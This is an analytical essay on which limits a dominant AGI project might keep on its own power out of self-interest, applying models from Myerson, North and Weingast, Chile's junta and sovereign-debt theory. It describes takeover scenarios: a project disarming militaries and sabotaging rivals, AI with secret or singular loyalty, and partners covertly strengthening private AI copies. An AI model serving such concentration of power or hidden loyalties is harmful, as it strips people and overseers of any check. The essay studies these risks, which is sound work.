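# Which checks a dominant AGI project would keep out of self-interest

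## When a check serves the one who could remove it

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some researchers think that the first project to succeed, whether a company, a government or a group of governments, could get so far ahead that nobody outside could force it to do anything. Such a project might still keep some limits on its own power out of self-interest. For example, outside reviewers catch errors, and people are less likely to resist a ruler whose power is limited. Economists and political scientists studied why kings and governments might keep such limits long before anyone asked the same about AI.

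A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other means that is large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, attributes the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *dominant project* is a private or public AGI project that has such an advantage or is close to having one.

### How a first AGI project could become a world government

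The research organisation Forethought sets out the argument briefly in *AGI and World Government* (2026). The paper assumes that developers can align AI, or make it reliably pursue the goals they choose. The first project to build AGI must then decide whom the AGI will obey. The most obvious choice is to give the project's own governing board the final say, including over later changes to the rules. The board would then control both the AGI and its successors.

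The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. If the explosion is large enough, the project soon has superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which gives it a decisive strategic advantage unless other actors step in quickly. Forethought imagines the project automating more than 99% of the economy, rapidly raising an army, disarming every other military without bloodshed and sabotaging rival attempts at superintelligence. The project could still hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice. Forethought calls these possibilities speculative and published the note as work in progress.

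How likely all this is depends on the speed, scale and concentration of progress. Speed matters because it can turn a short lead into a large one. Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Once AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same few months could mean a vast difference in ability. pimpale replies that if reaching superintelligence takes months or years instead of hours or weeks, several projects may develop it in parallel, which makes a decisive lead less likely.

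Scale depends on how long fast progress can last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, and its co-authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The answer depends largely on the returns to research effort. Once AI has taken over all of the research, progress speeds up if that number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates from past data range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If the number stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. That is a big assumption, because experiments need computing power and a training run can take three months or more. The data do not yet settle how much either would slow progress. Automation is moving quickly,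 though. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Concentration means how little the project needs from anyone outside it, and Forethought argues that this depends on who owns the project. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does and can take it over. A government project doesn't face that constraint, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking components until they got access to the models. A consortium of governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain would be less vulnerable to either threat.

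Researchers disagree about whether any lead would be decisive. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that the leading state would have to bring the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires demanding technical conditions to hold. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others think spies would soon erase the lead. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) argues that governments could prevent a decisive advantage, for instance by requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of systems trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. These objections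 make total domination less likely, but a project could still be very hard to coerce, and the same question about checks would then arise in a milder form.

### Three reasons a check can last

A *check* is an arrangement that lets someone other than the top leader see, question, delay or block the leader's decisions. When there are several AGI projects, competition provides some of the pressure to behave well. In a single project, Forethought warns, checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to reverse. It asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power.

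A dominant AGI project may keep a check because someone outside enforces it, because its leaders value it for its own sake, or because keeping it serves their own interests. The economist Douglass North made similar distinctions in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*. He traced enforcement to retaliation by the other party, people's own codes of conduct, social sanctions, or a coercive third party such as the state, and observed that enforcement is not a problem when keeping an agreement is in the other party's interest.

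No one above a ruler can enforce the ruler's promises. Citizens can take each other to court, but the ruler's own government runs the courts, and it will not enforce a promise against itself when breaking the promise is in its interest, which is when citizens need enforcement. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, call this the problem of ruler promises. Adding another enforcer creates the same problem with that enforcer. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), which takes its title from the Roman poet Juvenal, describes the resulting regress, in which each set of guards needs its own guards but the supply of guards is finite.

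Hurwicz's solution relied partly on conviction. He thought that some people, whom he called "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power, money or standing to discourage it in others. He believed such people exist, though they may be rare. But conviction is hard to rely on over time. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift" problem, in which officials leave, their successors want other things, and even the same person's aims may change as dominance comes within reach. Self-interest is most useful where there is no enforcer and nobody can be sure of the leaders' principles.

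That situation already exists in part. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. A company that honours the commitment will do so from conviction or self-interest.

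### Incentive-compatible and self-enforcing

A rule is *incentive-compatible* when following it is in each person's own interest. In an example from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, one child cuts a pie and the other chooses a piece, so the child who cuts has good reason to cut evenly. Hurwicz introduced the term in 1972 with a narrower meaning. Marginal Revolution's *Leonid Hurwicz, Nobel Laureate* (2007) reproduces his definition, which requires that reporting private information truthfully be each participant's best strategy whatever the others do.

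Economists later extended the idea from what people say to what they do. In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, Myerson (2009) considers a manager who can gain privately by misbehaving, which makes the project more likely to fail. If honest work succeeds nine times in ten, misconduct succeeds six times in ten and brings the manager $3 million, and the manager has no wealth to forfeit, the bonus for success must be at least $10 million. This is $3 million divided by 0.3, the difference in the probability of success, and with any smaller bonus the manager does better by cheating. In this model the bonus comes from an investor above the manager, but the leader of a dominant project has nobody above them, so any reward for keeping the rules has to come from somewhere else.

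Hurwicz also argued that a Nash equilibrium can still need enforcement. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and some game theorists conclude that it needs no enforcement. That conclusion considers only the moves the rules allow, and a player may do better by breaking the rules, as the child with the knife could by running off with the whole pie.

The most important thing a check forbids a dominant project to do is abolish the check. A *self-enforcing* check is one that those in power could remove but keep because removing it would leave them worse off. The political scientist Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that democracy itself must be self-enforcing, because it is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits.

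Magna Carta, the charter of limits on the English crown, shows that whether such limits hold can depend on their terms. King John disregarded the 1215 version within 90 days, but the reissued charter, in its final form of 1225, held. Leeson and Suarez explain the difference by three conditions. The limits must be clear and public, so that everyone knows when the ruler has crossed them; ruler and citizens must both gain from the bargain; and the bargain must benefit every group whose help a successful rebellion would need. In their analysis, the 1215 charter did not meet these conditions and the reissued one did. The ruler must gain too because, if a promise strips him of almost everything, breaking it and risking a revolt may be the better choice.

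Greif and Laitin (2004) argue in *A theory of endogenous institutional change* that an institution is self-enforcing only under certain conditions, and that its own workings can slowly erode those conditions until the old behaviour is no longer in people's interest.

### Weighing a check: R + pH against K

The following comparison is this reference's own organising device and comes from none of the works cited. Leaders keep a check when

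R + pH > K

R is the *cooperation value*, which is what the project would lose if a leader removed the check and others responded by withdrawing their help or resisting. The check lowers the chance of a serious mistake by p, and that mistake would cause the leaders a loss of H. The product of p and H is the *error value*, the expected loss that the check spares the leaders. K is the *cost of restraint*, which consists of delay, forgone options and the risk that someone turns the check against the leaders.

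Suppose a review board causes the leaders a loss of 50 units through delay and lost options. It lowers the chance of a ruinous mistake by two percentage points, and the mistake would cause them a loss of 1,000, so pH is 20. On those figures alone, they would abolish the board. If abolishing it would also drive away staff and suppliers whose help is worth 40, the board's total benefit to the leaders is 60 and they would keep it. If they found replacements for all those people, they would keep the board only if a mistake would cause them a loss of more than 2,500.

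R depends on what other people notice and what they can do about it. For example, Patell and Guest propose that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. The motive is America's own benefit, since frightened adversaries might otherwise start a preventive war. This restraint is valuable because of what those adversaries could do. By contrast, pH does not depend on anyone's goodwill or strength, because a design flaw that wrecks the leaders' own plans hurts them even if everyone else has lost the power to object.

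H includes only harm to the leaders. A blunder that harms only outsiders with no way to respond adds nothing to H, however terrible the blunder is. The leaders also act on their own estimates, and a leader who feels sure of being right will set p near zero.

Timing also matters, because the check must still serve the leaders' interests when they are able to drop it. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer, so an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it has the advantage and then break its promise. Patell and Guest call this problem a "power shift".

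### Advice, vetoes and whose interest counts

An *advisory* check can only inform or criticise, while a *binding* check can stop a decision. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing independent outsiders inside some AI companies to audit or supervise their research, citing American nuclear and banking regulators as models. An auditor who only reports findings is an advisory check, and a supervisor who can withhold permission is a binding one. Leaders risk little by accepting advice, since they can ignore it, but it prevents only the mistakes they are willing to hear about. A veto also stops the mistakes they insist on, and it may reassure outsiders more. But it raises K, because whoever holds it can use it to bargain or to push the leaders out, so a leader who gladly keeps an inspector may still refuse a veto.

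The interests of the project and its top leader can also differ. A board that can dismiss the chief executive may save a company from errors far more harmful than the delay it causes, but the chief executive risks losing the job. Forethought expects that a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them or start ignoring them. R, H and K therefore have to be the values for whoever can remove the check, and that person may remove it even if it benefits the project as a whole.

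There are three positions on whether restraint serves the most powerful actor. The first is that restraint benefits even that actor because, as Myerson argues, only large future rewards keep high officials from abusing their power, and a leader must be credibly committed to delivering them. The second is that restraint is no longer in the actor's interest once it needs nobody's cooperation. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that loyal AI could bring this about by replacing the supporters on whom even dictators now rely. The third is that a ruler whose power is secure needs few checks in the first place.

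## Accepting limits to win supporters, lenders and co-leaders

Few people reach power alone. They need followers to fight or campaign for them, lenders to finance them and often partners of nearly equal strength. All of these people want to know what will happen to them once the leader needs them less, and a leader who can't reassure them gets less help. Even the strongest actor can therefore gain help by accepting limits that make its promises believable.

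### Myerson's model of a leader and a court

Myerson (2008) models this argument mathematically in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. An island yields a steady revenue to whoever rules it. A leader becomes ruler by defeating the previous one in battle, and stays ruler by defeating challengers, who appear at random. Each leader brings supporters, whom Myerson calls captains, and each captain loses something in every battle. Between battles the ruler can govern without the captains, because the population accepts whoever won the last battle.

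The leader can pay his captains only from the island's revenue, so they have to fight first and collect afterwards. By then he has what he wanted, and no higher authority can make him pay. Captains who expect him to keep the money won't fight, so he loses the battle for lack of an army.

If a leader has n captains and the rival has m, the leader wins with probability

P(n | m) = n^s / (n^s + m^s)

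Armies of equal size are equally likely to win. The number s measures how much size matters. When s is 1.5, an army twice as large as its rival wins about 74% of the time.

In Myerson's numerical example, s is 1.5, the island yields 90 a year (taking a year as the unit of time) and a battle costs each captain 5. A challenger appears every five years on average, and everyone discounts future income at 5% a year. If both sides in every battle have 30 captains, each captain demands an income of 2.5 a year for as long as the leader rules. That position is worth 10 after allowing for later battles and the risk of defeat. A captain has an even chance of getting it, so his expected gain is 5, which just covers the cost of fighting. Thirty captains cost the ruler 75 a year. He keeps the other 15 a year until a challenger defeats him, and that income is worth 100.

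If he pays nobody, he keeps the whole 90 but loses to the next challenger, who faces no army. That is worth 360, so he would rather cheat. Whether he can get away with it depends on what the captains learn and what they can do about it, and Myerson compares three arrangements:

- An absolute leader deals with each captain separately. A captain whom he cheats leaves, but the others don't find out.
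- A leader with a weak court lets the captains meet and talk. If he cheats one of them, none of them will fight for him next time.
- A leader with a strong court faces captains who can also depose him at once.

In the table, v(n | m) is the value of ruling in peacetime while paying n captains the lowest income they will accept. B is the yearly revenue, δ is the discount rate, and λ is the average number of challengers per year.

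| Arrangement | Condition for keeping n captains | With 30 captains on each side | Largest rival army against which the leader can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute leader | Paying all n is worth at least as much to him as paying any smaller number | Fails (100 is less than 360) | 12.0 |
| Weak court | v(n \| m) ≥ B/(δ + λ) | Fails (100 is less than 360) | 16.1 |
| Strong court | v(n \| m) ≥ 0 | Holds | 38.1 |

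The army of 30 comes out of the model itself. Myerson assumes that a leader can renegotiate the size of the coalition with his followers on the eve of any battle. An army size is *negotiation-proof* if, when every rival has an army of that size, no leader could do better by agreeing on a different one:

w(m | m) = max over n of w(n | m)

Here w is the leader's expected payoff just before the battle. If c is the cost of a battle to each captain and s is below 2, the solution is

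m = Bs / [c(4δ + 2λ + sλ)]

With the numbers above, this is 135 divided by 4.5, or 30. A leader with a strong court has an even chance of a prize worth 100, so his expected payoff is 50. Against rivals of that size, an absolute leader or one with a weak court can't recruit any captains, and his expected payoff is zero. The leader therefore gains by giving his followers the power to remove him.

Once victory has removed the danger, the same leader would rather pay about 23 captains than 30, and would rather pay none if he could do so safely. In the comparison R + pH > K, the cooperation value R is high before the battle because he has no army without the court. After the battle, R stays high only because the court can still depose him.

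In a court of this kind, each captain supports the leader because he expects the others to, and if one stops attending, the rest can infer that something is wrong. Myerson thinks a written constitution can gain force in the same way, if supporters come to see a breach of it as equivalent to cheating one of them. But this protects only people the courtiers regard as their own, so a leader who cheats outsiders may lose no support.

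Ivan the Terrible and Stalin are obvious counterexamples, since they terrorised their own courtiers. Myerson replies that such rulers sow suspicion so that nobody dares to coordinate against them. He treats them as exceptions, whose early supporters misjudged them and would not have helped them to power had they foreseen this. That is a large concession, because it means that a leader needs to accept a court only if his followers can predict well what he will do without one.

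### Lenders and the English crown

A lender faces the same difficulty as a captain, because the lender hands over the money first and the ruler decides later whether to repay it. England's Stuart kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal and insisted on renewing the loan. The lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt.

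In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took control of public finance. North and Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that this made the government's promises credible. The crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will or raise money on its own authority. People with wealth to lend had representatives who could veto a default. The Bank of England, which lenders founded in 1694, made default harder still, because it handled the government's loans and would have had to stop payments if the government stopped paying it interest.

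The settlement left the king with less freedom but far more money. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%, and reached £54 million in 1720. The government paid 14% on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, 6–8% at the end of that decade and 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that the settlement enforced itself because Parliament had already removed two kings and could credibly remove another, and because it voted William enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France in return for its new powers.

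Later historians have questioned almost every link in this account, beginning with interest rates. *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* (Sussman 2022) reconstructs the rates the city's government paid its lenders. They fell by 3.5 percentage points over the century and briefly matched Amsterdam's at 4% around 1680, before the revolution. After 1688, London's rates diverged from Amsterdam's again until the 1730s. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (Sussman and Yafeh 2006) finds that the national government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for four decades, partly because of wars and instability. It concludes that markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

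*Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage 2002) raises a different objection, that lenders gained more from having allies in power than from having power divided. Most members of Parliament were landowners, who could have cut their own taxes by defaulting on the debt. Lenders were safe only because they belonged to the Whig party, whose landowning members backed them in exchange for votes on religion, foreign policy and the royal succession. When the rival Tories took over in 1710, the Bank of England's shares fell by 20% in a few months and the government had to pay more to borrow, although the constitution had not changed. Stasavage's estimate, from a small number of loans, associates full Whig control with interest rates about two percentage points lower than full Tory control. In France, one proposal for limited government in 1715 was meant to make it easier to repudiate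 the debt. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage 2007) dates the consolidation of Britain's credit to 1715, when the Whigs gained unchecked control of the government.

In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) accepts some of this criticism but still defends 1688 as a turning point. Lenders who distrust a ruler mostly lend less instead of charging more, since a higher rate gives the ruler more reason to default. The amount borrowed is therefore better evidence of their trust than the interest rate. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but it had £29.6 million by 1715. Cox also thinks Parliament controlled the king more by granting taxes for short periods than by threatening to depose him. The revenue that Parliament could let expire rose from about 7% of the crown's income under James II to 69% under William and Mary.

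The revolution let the crown borrow on a new scale, but a formal veto reassured lenders only when the lenders' allies held it. England is weaker evidence that strong rulers choose such limits. North and Weingast write that the winners forced the limits on the crown, often violently, and that a king with a standing army might well have prevailed. According to Cox, William agreed to a national debt under Parliament's control only in 1693, when he was desperate for war funds and part of his revenue was about to expire.

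### Allies who fear the dictator

Supporters and lenders rank below the ruler, but many dictators also share power with allies who could replace them. In *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, Boix and Svolik (2013) ask why such regimes set up parties, legislatures and advisory councils that may constrain the leader. They argue that, because the regime is secretive, an ally who receives less than he expected can't tell whether the regime had a bad year or the dictator is cheating. If he waits, a cheating dictator grows stronger, but if he rebels, he may destroy a bargain that was working. Institutions in which the allies regularly meet and see what the government is doing reduce this uncertainty. They also help the dictator by preventing rebellions that start from a misunderstanding.

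Meetings and information are of little use to allies who can't act on what they learn. Boix and Svolik argue that power-sharing succeeds only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel, and that institutions become ineffective or collapse when one side of the ruling coalition grows too strong. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, an earlier version of the work (Boix and Svolik 2009), attributes the threat to the allies' actual political opportunities, and explicitly not to their coordinating on a shared belief. Myerson gives more weight to beliefs, since in his account courtiers can bring a leader down simply by all losing confidence in him. If Boix and Svolik are right, a council is no longer a check once its members lose the means to resist, even if it keeps meeting.

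*Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that courts and legislatures can't easily restrain a dictator, because they serve the interests of whoever appoints them. A dictator does better to let a political party make appointments, which can then offer ambitious people a long career if they stay loyal to the system.

The voting rule is another design problem, which Bandeira (2024) analyzes in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*. In the model, a leader promises a tax rate, citizens invest, and the leader is then tempted to raise the rate. He can bribe enough legislators to approve the increase, or overrule the legislature and repress those who voted against him. Take a council of nine. If one vote is enough to approve the increase, he needs to bribe only one member. If approval must be unanimous, bribery is expensive, but there may be only one dissenter,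 whom he can easily repress. Under majority rule, he has to bribe five members or repress at least five. The legislators resist because one of them may take the leader's place. Bandeira finds that punishing the leader afterward is not enough, and that someone must have a reason to oppose him during the breach.

Leaders can choose to share power even without public pressure. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2015) models a ruling elite whose members hold elections and respect the results because elections are a better way to share power among themselves, even though citizens pose no threat of revolt.

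### Chile's junta

Chile's military dictatorship had a ruling coalition of roughly this kind. In September 1973 the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police overthrew the elected government and formed a junta. Augusto Pinochet, the army commander, soon became president. But a decree of June 1974 left lawmaking to the junta and required unanimity, so any commander could block a law that Pinochet wanted.

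This rule did not make the individual commanders safe. Gustavo Leigh, who led the air force, resisted Pinochet's growing power, and in July 1978 the rest of the junta removed him. But his successor, Fernando Matthei, took over both his command and his seat, so the air force still had a veto backed by armed men. This explains how unanimity could work in Chile despite the weakness that Bandeira identifies, since a lone dissenter who commands an air force is much harder to crush than an ordinary legislator.

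The 1980 constitution gave Pinochet an eight-year presidential term from March 1981, kept the junta as the legislature and created a Constitutional Court. Before the term ended, the commanders had to agree on a candidate for the next term, and voters would accept or reject that candidate in a plebiscite. The government planned to hold the vote without the independent electoral tribunal described in the constitution, but in 1985 the Constitutional Court ruled that the tribunal had to oversee it. Several later rulings on electoral law also made a fair vote more likely.

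Pinochet's regime obeyed the rulings, although they threatened its hold on power. *How Judges Can Challenge Dictators and Get Away with It* (Verdugo 2021) explains this as a "constitutional paradox". The judges relied on the regime's own constitution, so Pinochet and the junta could either accept a ruling they disliked or discredit the document that justified their rule. Defiance would also have split their supporters. Verdugo draws on the political scientist Robert Barros, whose account of how the constitution came to limit the dictatorship stresses divisions within the coalition.

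In August 1988 the commanders nominated Pinochet for another term, and on 5 October about 55% of voters rejected him. That night, before the government admitted defeat, Matthei told reporters that the opposition had won, and the other commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. Apart from any respect for the voters, they had good reason to refuse, because if they had helped him overturn the constitution, he would no longer have been bound by the rules that gave them a veto. A civilian president took office in March 1990.

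Chile is a favourable case, and the commanders' vetoes were only part of the cause. An organised opposition and foreign governments pressed for a fair vote, and the constitution let Pinochet stay on as army commander, so he had much less to lose from defeat. Verdugo also points out that the Constitutional Court often served the regime's interests and judges who challenge dictators usually suffer for it.

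### What changes when a project has no rivals

An AGI project still racing others resembles Myerson's leader before the battle. It needs engineers, investors, chip suppliers and a tolerant government, and some of them will help only if they trust it with the AGI it builds. Accepting a strong board or an outside veto could win support that a less restrained rival can't get.

The resemblance is imperfect even at this stage. Myerson's captains have to wait for their reward, whereas a company can pay high salaries and let its employees sell shares long before it builds AGI. Staff who have already been paid have less need for a court to protect their future claims. They might still want one for other reasons, such as fear of what the leader would do with the AGI, but the leader can recruit people who don't share that fear.

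Once a project dominates, the challengers disappear, and Myerson's formulas give some idea of how much its supporters' power depends on them. A leader with only a weak court can never credibly promise supporters more than a fraction λ/(δ + λ) of the revenue, where λ is the rate at which challengers appear and δ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, this limit is 80% if a challenger appears every five years on average, 17% if one appears every hundred years, and 2% if one appears every thousand. The limit falls because these supporters can punish the leader only by refusing to fight the next challenger, which gives them almost no power over a leader who expects none.

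A strong court does not depend on outside rivals in this way, because its members can remove the leader themselves. A project could therefore be invulnerable to the rest of the world and still have a leader who must keep promises to the people inside it. But AGI may weaken those people too. Employees can stop a company today by refusing to work, but they lose that power once AI does the research, runs the data centres and guards the buildings. If the AI systems have *singular loyalty*, meaning they obey one leader instead of an institution or the law, nobody inside can depose that leader.

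Myerson notes that courtiers must also control whom the leader recruits, since a leader who could always find new supporters would have no reason to pay the old ones. Recruiting by copying an AI system costs very little. Medieval kings treated replaceable lenders in much the same way. North and Weingast report that Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants could lend to him on a larger scale, and that Philip IV of France treated the Templars, a wealthy military order, similarly. A project that had automated most of the economy would hardly need lenders.

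England's settlement also relied on the crown having neither a standing army to crush Parliament nor, after 1641, the central administration that had enforced earlier royal seizures. North and Weingast think the lack of such an administration restrained Parliament too, because neither side had an apparatus ready for taking people's property. A dominant AGI project's AI would serve as both an army and an administration from the start.

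Far-sighted supporters would ask for a check that still works after the project has won. A board seat gives them little protection if the leader can later ignore the board. The most obvious place for the check is in the AI itself, for example a requirement that it act on major orders only with several people's consent. Supporters would have to obtain this while the project still needed them. Parliament used similar leverage when it made short tax grants, never giving the king so much at once that he could do without the next grant.

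### Several leaders with equal access to the AI

Mutual fear could still restrain a dominant project if several people or organisations controlled its AI and none could overpower the rest. Suppose three partners each have an equal share of the AI's power and of everything the project produces. We can roughly estimate their incentives with Myerson's contest function, with s again at 1.5. A partner who attacks the other two has a 26% chance of winning. Since a peaceful partner already has a third of everything, attacking alone would leave a partner worse off on average.

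If two partners join against the third, they win 74% of the time and split the total evenly, so each can expect 37% of it instead of 33%. This small gain disappears if the fight would destroy more than about a tenth of the total. If one partner's systems become twice as powerful as each of the others', that partner has an even chance against both together and will attack unless the fight would destroy more than a third of the total.

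These figures are only an illustration, but they show why the balance that Boix and Svolik require would be hard to keep with AI. Military commanders rarely double their strength in secret within a few weeks, but a partner might do so by using extra computing power to improve a private copy of the AI. So equal access on the first day is not enough. The partners would have to see how much computing power each of them uses and what each asks the AI to do. They would also need some assurance that none of them had given it a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent master.

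A single shared AI that requires joint consent would avoid a race between private copies, and it would change the choice of voting rule. In Bandeira's model, unanimity is risky because the leader can overrule the vote and crush a lone dissenter. If the AI reliably refused to act without consent, the leader could not overrule the vote. The main remaining danger would be collusion or bribery, which unanimity makes hardest. The drawback is deadlock, since any partner could hold up an urgent decision to extract concessions. The arrangement could also fail if anyone were able to retrain the AI alone, because they could remove the consent requirement.

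Another of Myerson's results suggests that partners in a dominant project have more reason to push one another out once they have nobody outside it to fear. He considers an oligarchy whose members share the revenue equally, so each additional member reduces the others' shares. They accept more members because they need to defeat challengers. In his example, an oligarchy settles at 18 members, compared with 30 supporters for a single leader with a strong court. If challengers appear less than once every twenty years, the members always prefer a group smaller than their rivals', and the equilibrium size falls to zero.

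Whether partners could keep their vetoes would depend largely on where their strength came from. Chile's commanders kept theirs because each led a separate armed service, which remained in place even if its commander was removed. Company directors have no such organizations of their own, and a chief executive who could choose their successors would soon have a friendly board. Governments in a joint AGI project would start out more like the commanders, with their own armies, taxes and officials. But Forethought imagines a dominant project disarming every other military, and if that included the partners' own forces, their vetoes would depend entirely on the shared AI.

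Even a stable balance among co-leaders protects mainly the co-leaders. The commanders in Chile's junta needed rules to protect themselves from one another, and they followed most of them for sixteen years. During that time their regime killed or abducted more than 3,000 people, who had no vote in the junta and no means of threatening it.

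## Reputation and legitimacy as substitutes for force

People outside a project can't depose its leader, but they can refuse to deal with the project or obey it. Forcing them takes resources and may start a fight. The project needs much less force if others trust it and accept its power as rightful, so it may agree to limits to win their trust, much as Myerson's leader agrees to a court in order to raise an army.

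### What trust is worth

Economists model reputation as a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other again and again. Suppose that others trust an actor until it breaks a promise and never trust it afterwards. Let v be the value of their trust in each period, g the gain from breaking the promise, and d the weight the actor gives to the next period compared with the present one. The actor keeps the promise when

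v·d/(1−d) ≥ g

The left side adds up the value of trust in all future periods. If d is 0.9 and v is 10, trust is worth 90, and the actor keeps a promise whenever breaking it would gain less than 90. If v falls to 1, trust is worth only 9, and the actor will break many promises it used to keep, even though its patience and the temptations haven't changed.

The incentive is also weaker if others soon trust the project again after a breach. If they withhold their trust for only five periods, the value of keeping it falls from 90 to about 37. The incentive is stronger for a more patient project. With d at 0.99, trust is worth 99 even if v is only 1, so a project that planned centuries ahead might keep its word for the sake of small benefits.

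Patience helps much less when the gain is permanent, as it would be if a project seized a territory or an industry and kept it. If breaking a promise brings s in every period from now on, the actor keeps the promise only when v·d is at least s. With v at 1, even an extremely patient actor breaks its promise for any permanent gain above 1 a period.

Lost trust counts toward R in the comparison R + pH > K only if outsiders regard removing the check as a breach. An AI company that drops a safety pledge today may lose customers, recruits and the goodwill of regulators. A dominant project would need less from such people, which would lower v, and could take more, which would raise g.

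### Why a good name may not support a loan

Governments that borrow abroad are a natural test of whether reputation can replace force, since no court can easily make them pay. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* models a government that repays because the short-run gain from repudiating its debt is smaller than the long-run cost of losing lenders' trust. In the model, lenders punish unjustified repudiation but forgive a default caused by circumstances that both sides had implicitly allowed for.

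Bulow and Rogoff (1988) prove in *Sovereign Debt* that this incentive can fail completely. A small country borrows partly to protect itself against bad years. If it defaults, lenders refuse it new loans, but it can still save abroad or buy insurance, paying in advance with the money it would have sent them.

Suppose, for example, that good and bad years are equally likely and the interest rate is 5%. The country pays its lenders 25 in a good year and receives 15 from them in a bad one, so on average it pays 5 a year. In a good year it defaults and keeps the 25. It spends about 19 of this on a contract with another foreign investor, who will pay the country 40 if the next year is bad and nothing if it is good. The price is fair because the investor expects to pay out 20 a year later. The country buys the same contract every year. In good years it now pays 19 instead of 25, and in bad years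 it has 21 left after renewing the contract, instead of 15. It is better off every year, so lenders who foresee this would not lend to it.

Bulow and Rogoff conclude that lenders need some direct way to hurt a country that defaults, such as interfering with its trade. Even then, they can safely lend no more than the value of the expected penalties, and a good repayment record does not raise that limit. The proof assumes that many investors compete for the country's business and that courts in the investors' own countries make them honour their contracts. It covers only a reputation for repaying loans, and Bulow and Rogoff acknowledge that a default might do wider damage, for example by setting off a trade war.

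Cole and Kehoe (1997) reply in *Models of Sovereign Debt* with a model in which a government that proves untrustworthy in one relationship loses trust in its others too. The threat of this wider loss can support large amounts of debt, since a defaulter that can find new lenders may still be unable to replace everyone else who now distrusts it.

Which side is right depends on whether a promise-breaker can get elsewhere what the people it cheated used to provide. An AGI project that cheated one chip supplier might alarm all the others, as in Cole and Kehoe's model, and this would hurt the project if it still needed them. Once its own AI could do their work, it could replace them all. It would then be even freer than the defaulting country in Bulow and Rogoff's model, which still has to find honest foreigners to hold its savings.

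### Legitimacy as a saving on coercion

An actor has *legitimacy* when those affected by its power believe it has a right to that power and therefore comply without force. A reputation for keeping promises can contribute to legitimacy, as can elections, tradition or religion.

In his essay "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), the philosopher David Hume asked how a few people can govern so many. The governed are always stronger, he argued, so their governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of military despots. A Roman emperor could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards by their opinion. That opinion included the beliefs that the government was useful and that the ruler had a right to rule.

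The political scientist Margaret Levi applied a similar idea to taxation in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). She called paying taxes "quasi-voluntary compliance" because people choose to pay, but the state punishes those it catches evading. People are more willing to pay when they trust the ruler to keep his or her side of the bargain and expect others to pay too. A ruler who breaks the bargain therefore has to spend more on inspectors and police to collect the same revenue.

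Suppose a country has a million taxpayers and forcing each one to pay would cost the government $200 a year. If 90% pay willingly, the government saves $180 million a year, so it has good reason to keep a parliament or audit office that sustains their willingness. If AI surveillance cut the cost of forcing each person to $2, the saving would be only $1.8 million. Hume's argument that a ruler depends on the opinion of his guards would also fail if the guards were machines with no opinion about who should rule.

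### Ikenberry on restraint after victory

A powerful state can rely less on coercion abroad in the same way. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asks what a state does with the "windfall" of power from winning a major war. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. A lasting order requires weaker states to believe that the winner will neither dominate nor abandon them. To convince them, the winner joins institutions that limit how it can use its power, and in return the weaker states commit to an arrangement that suits it.

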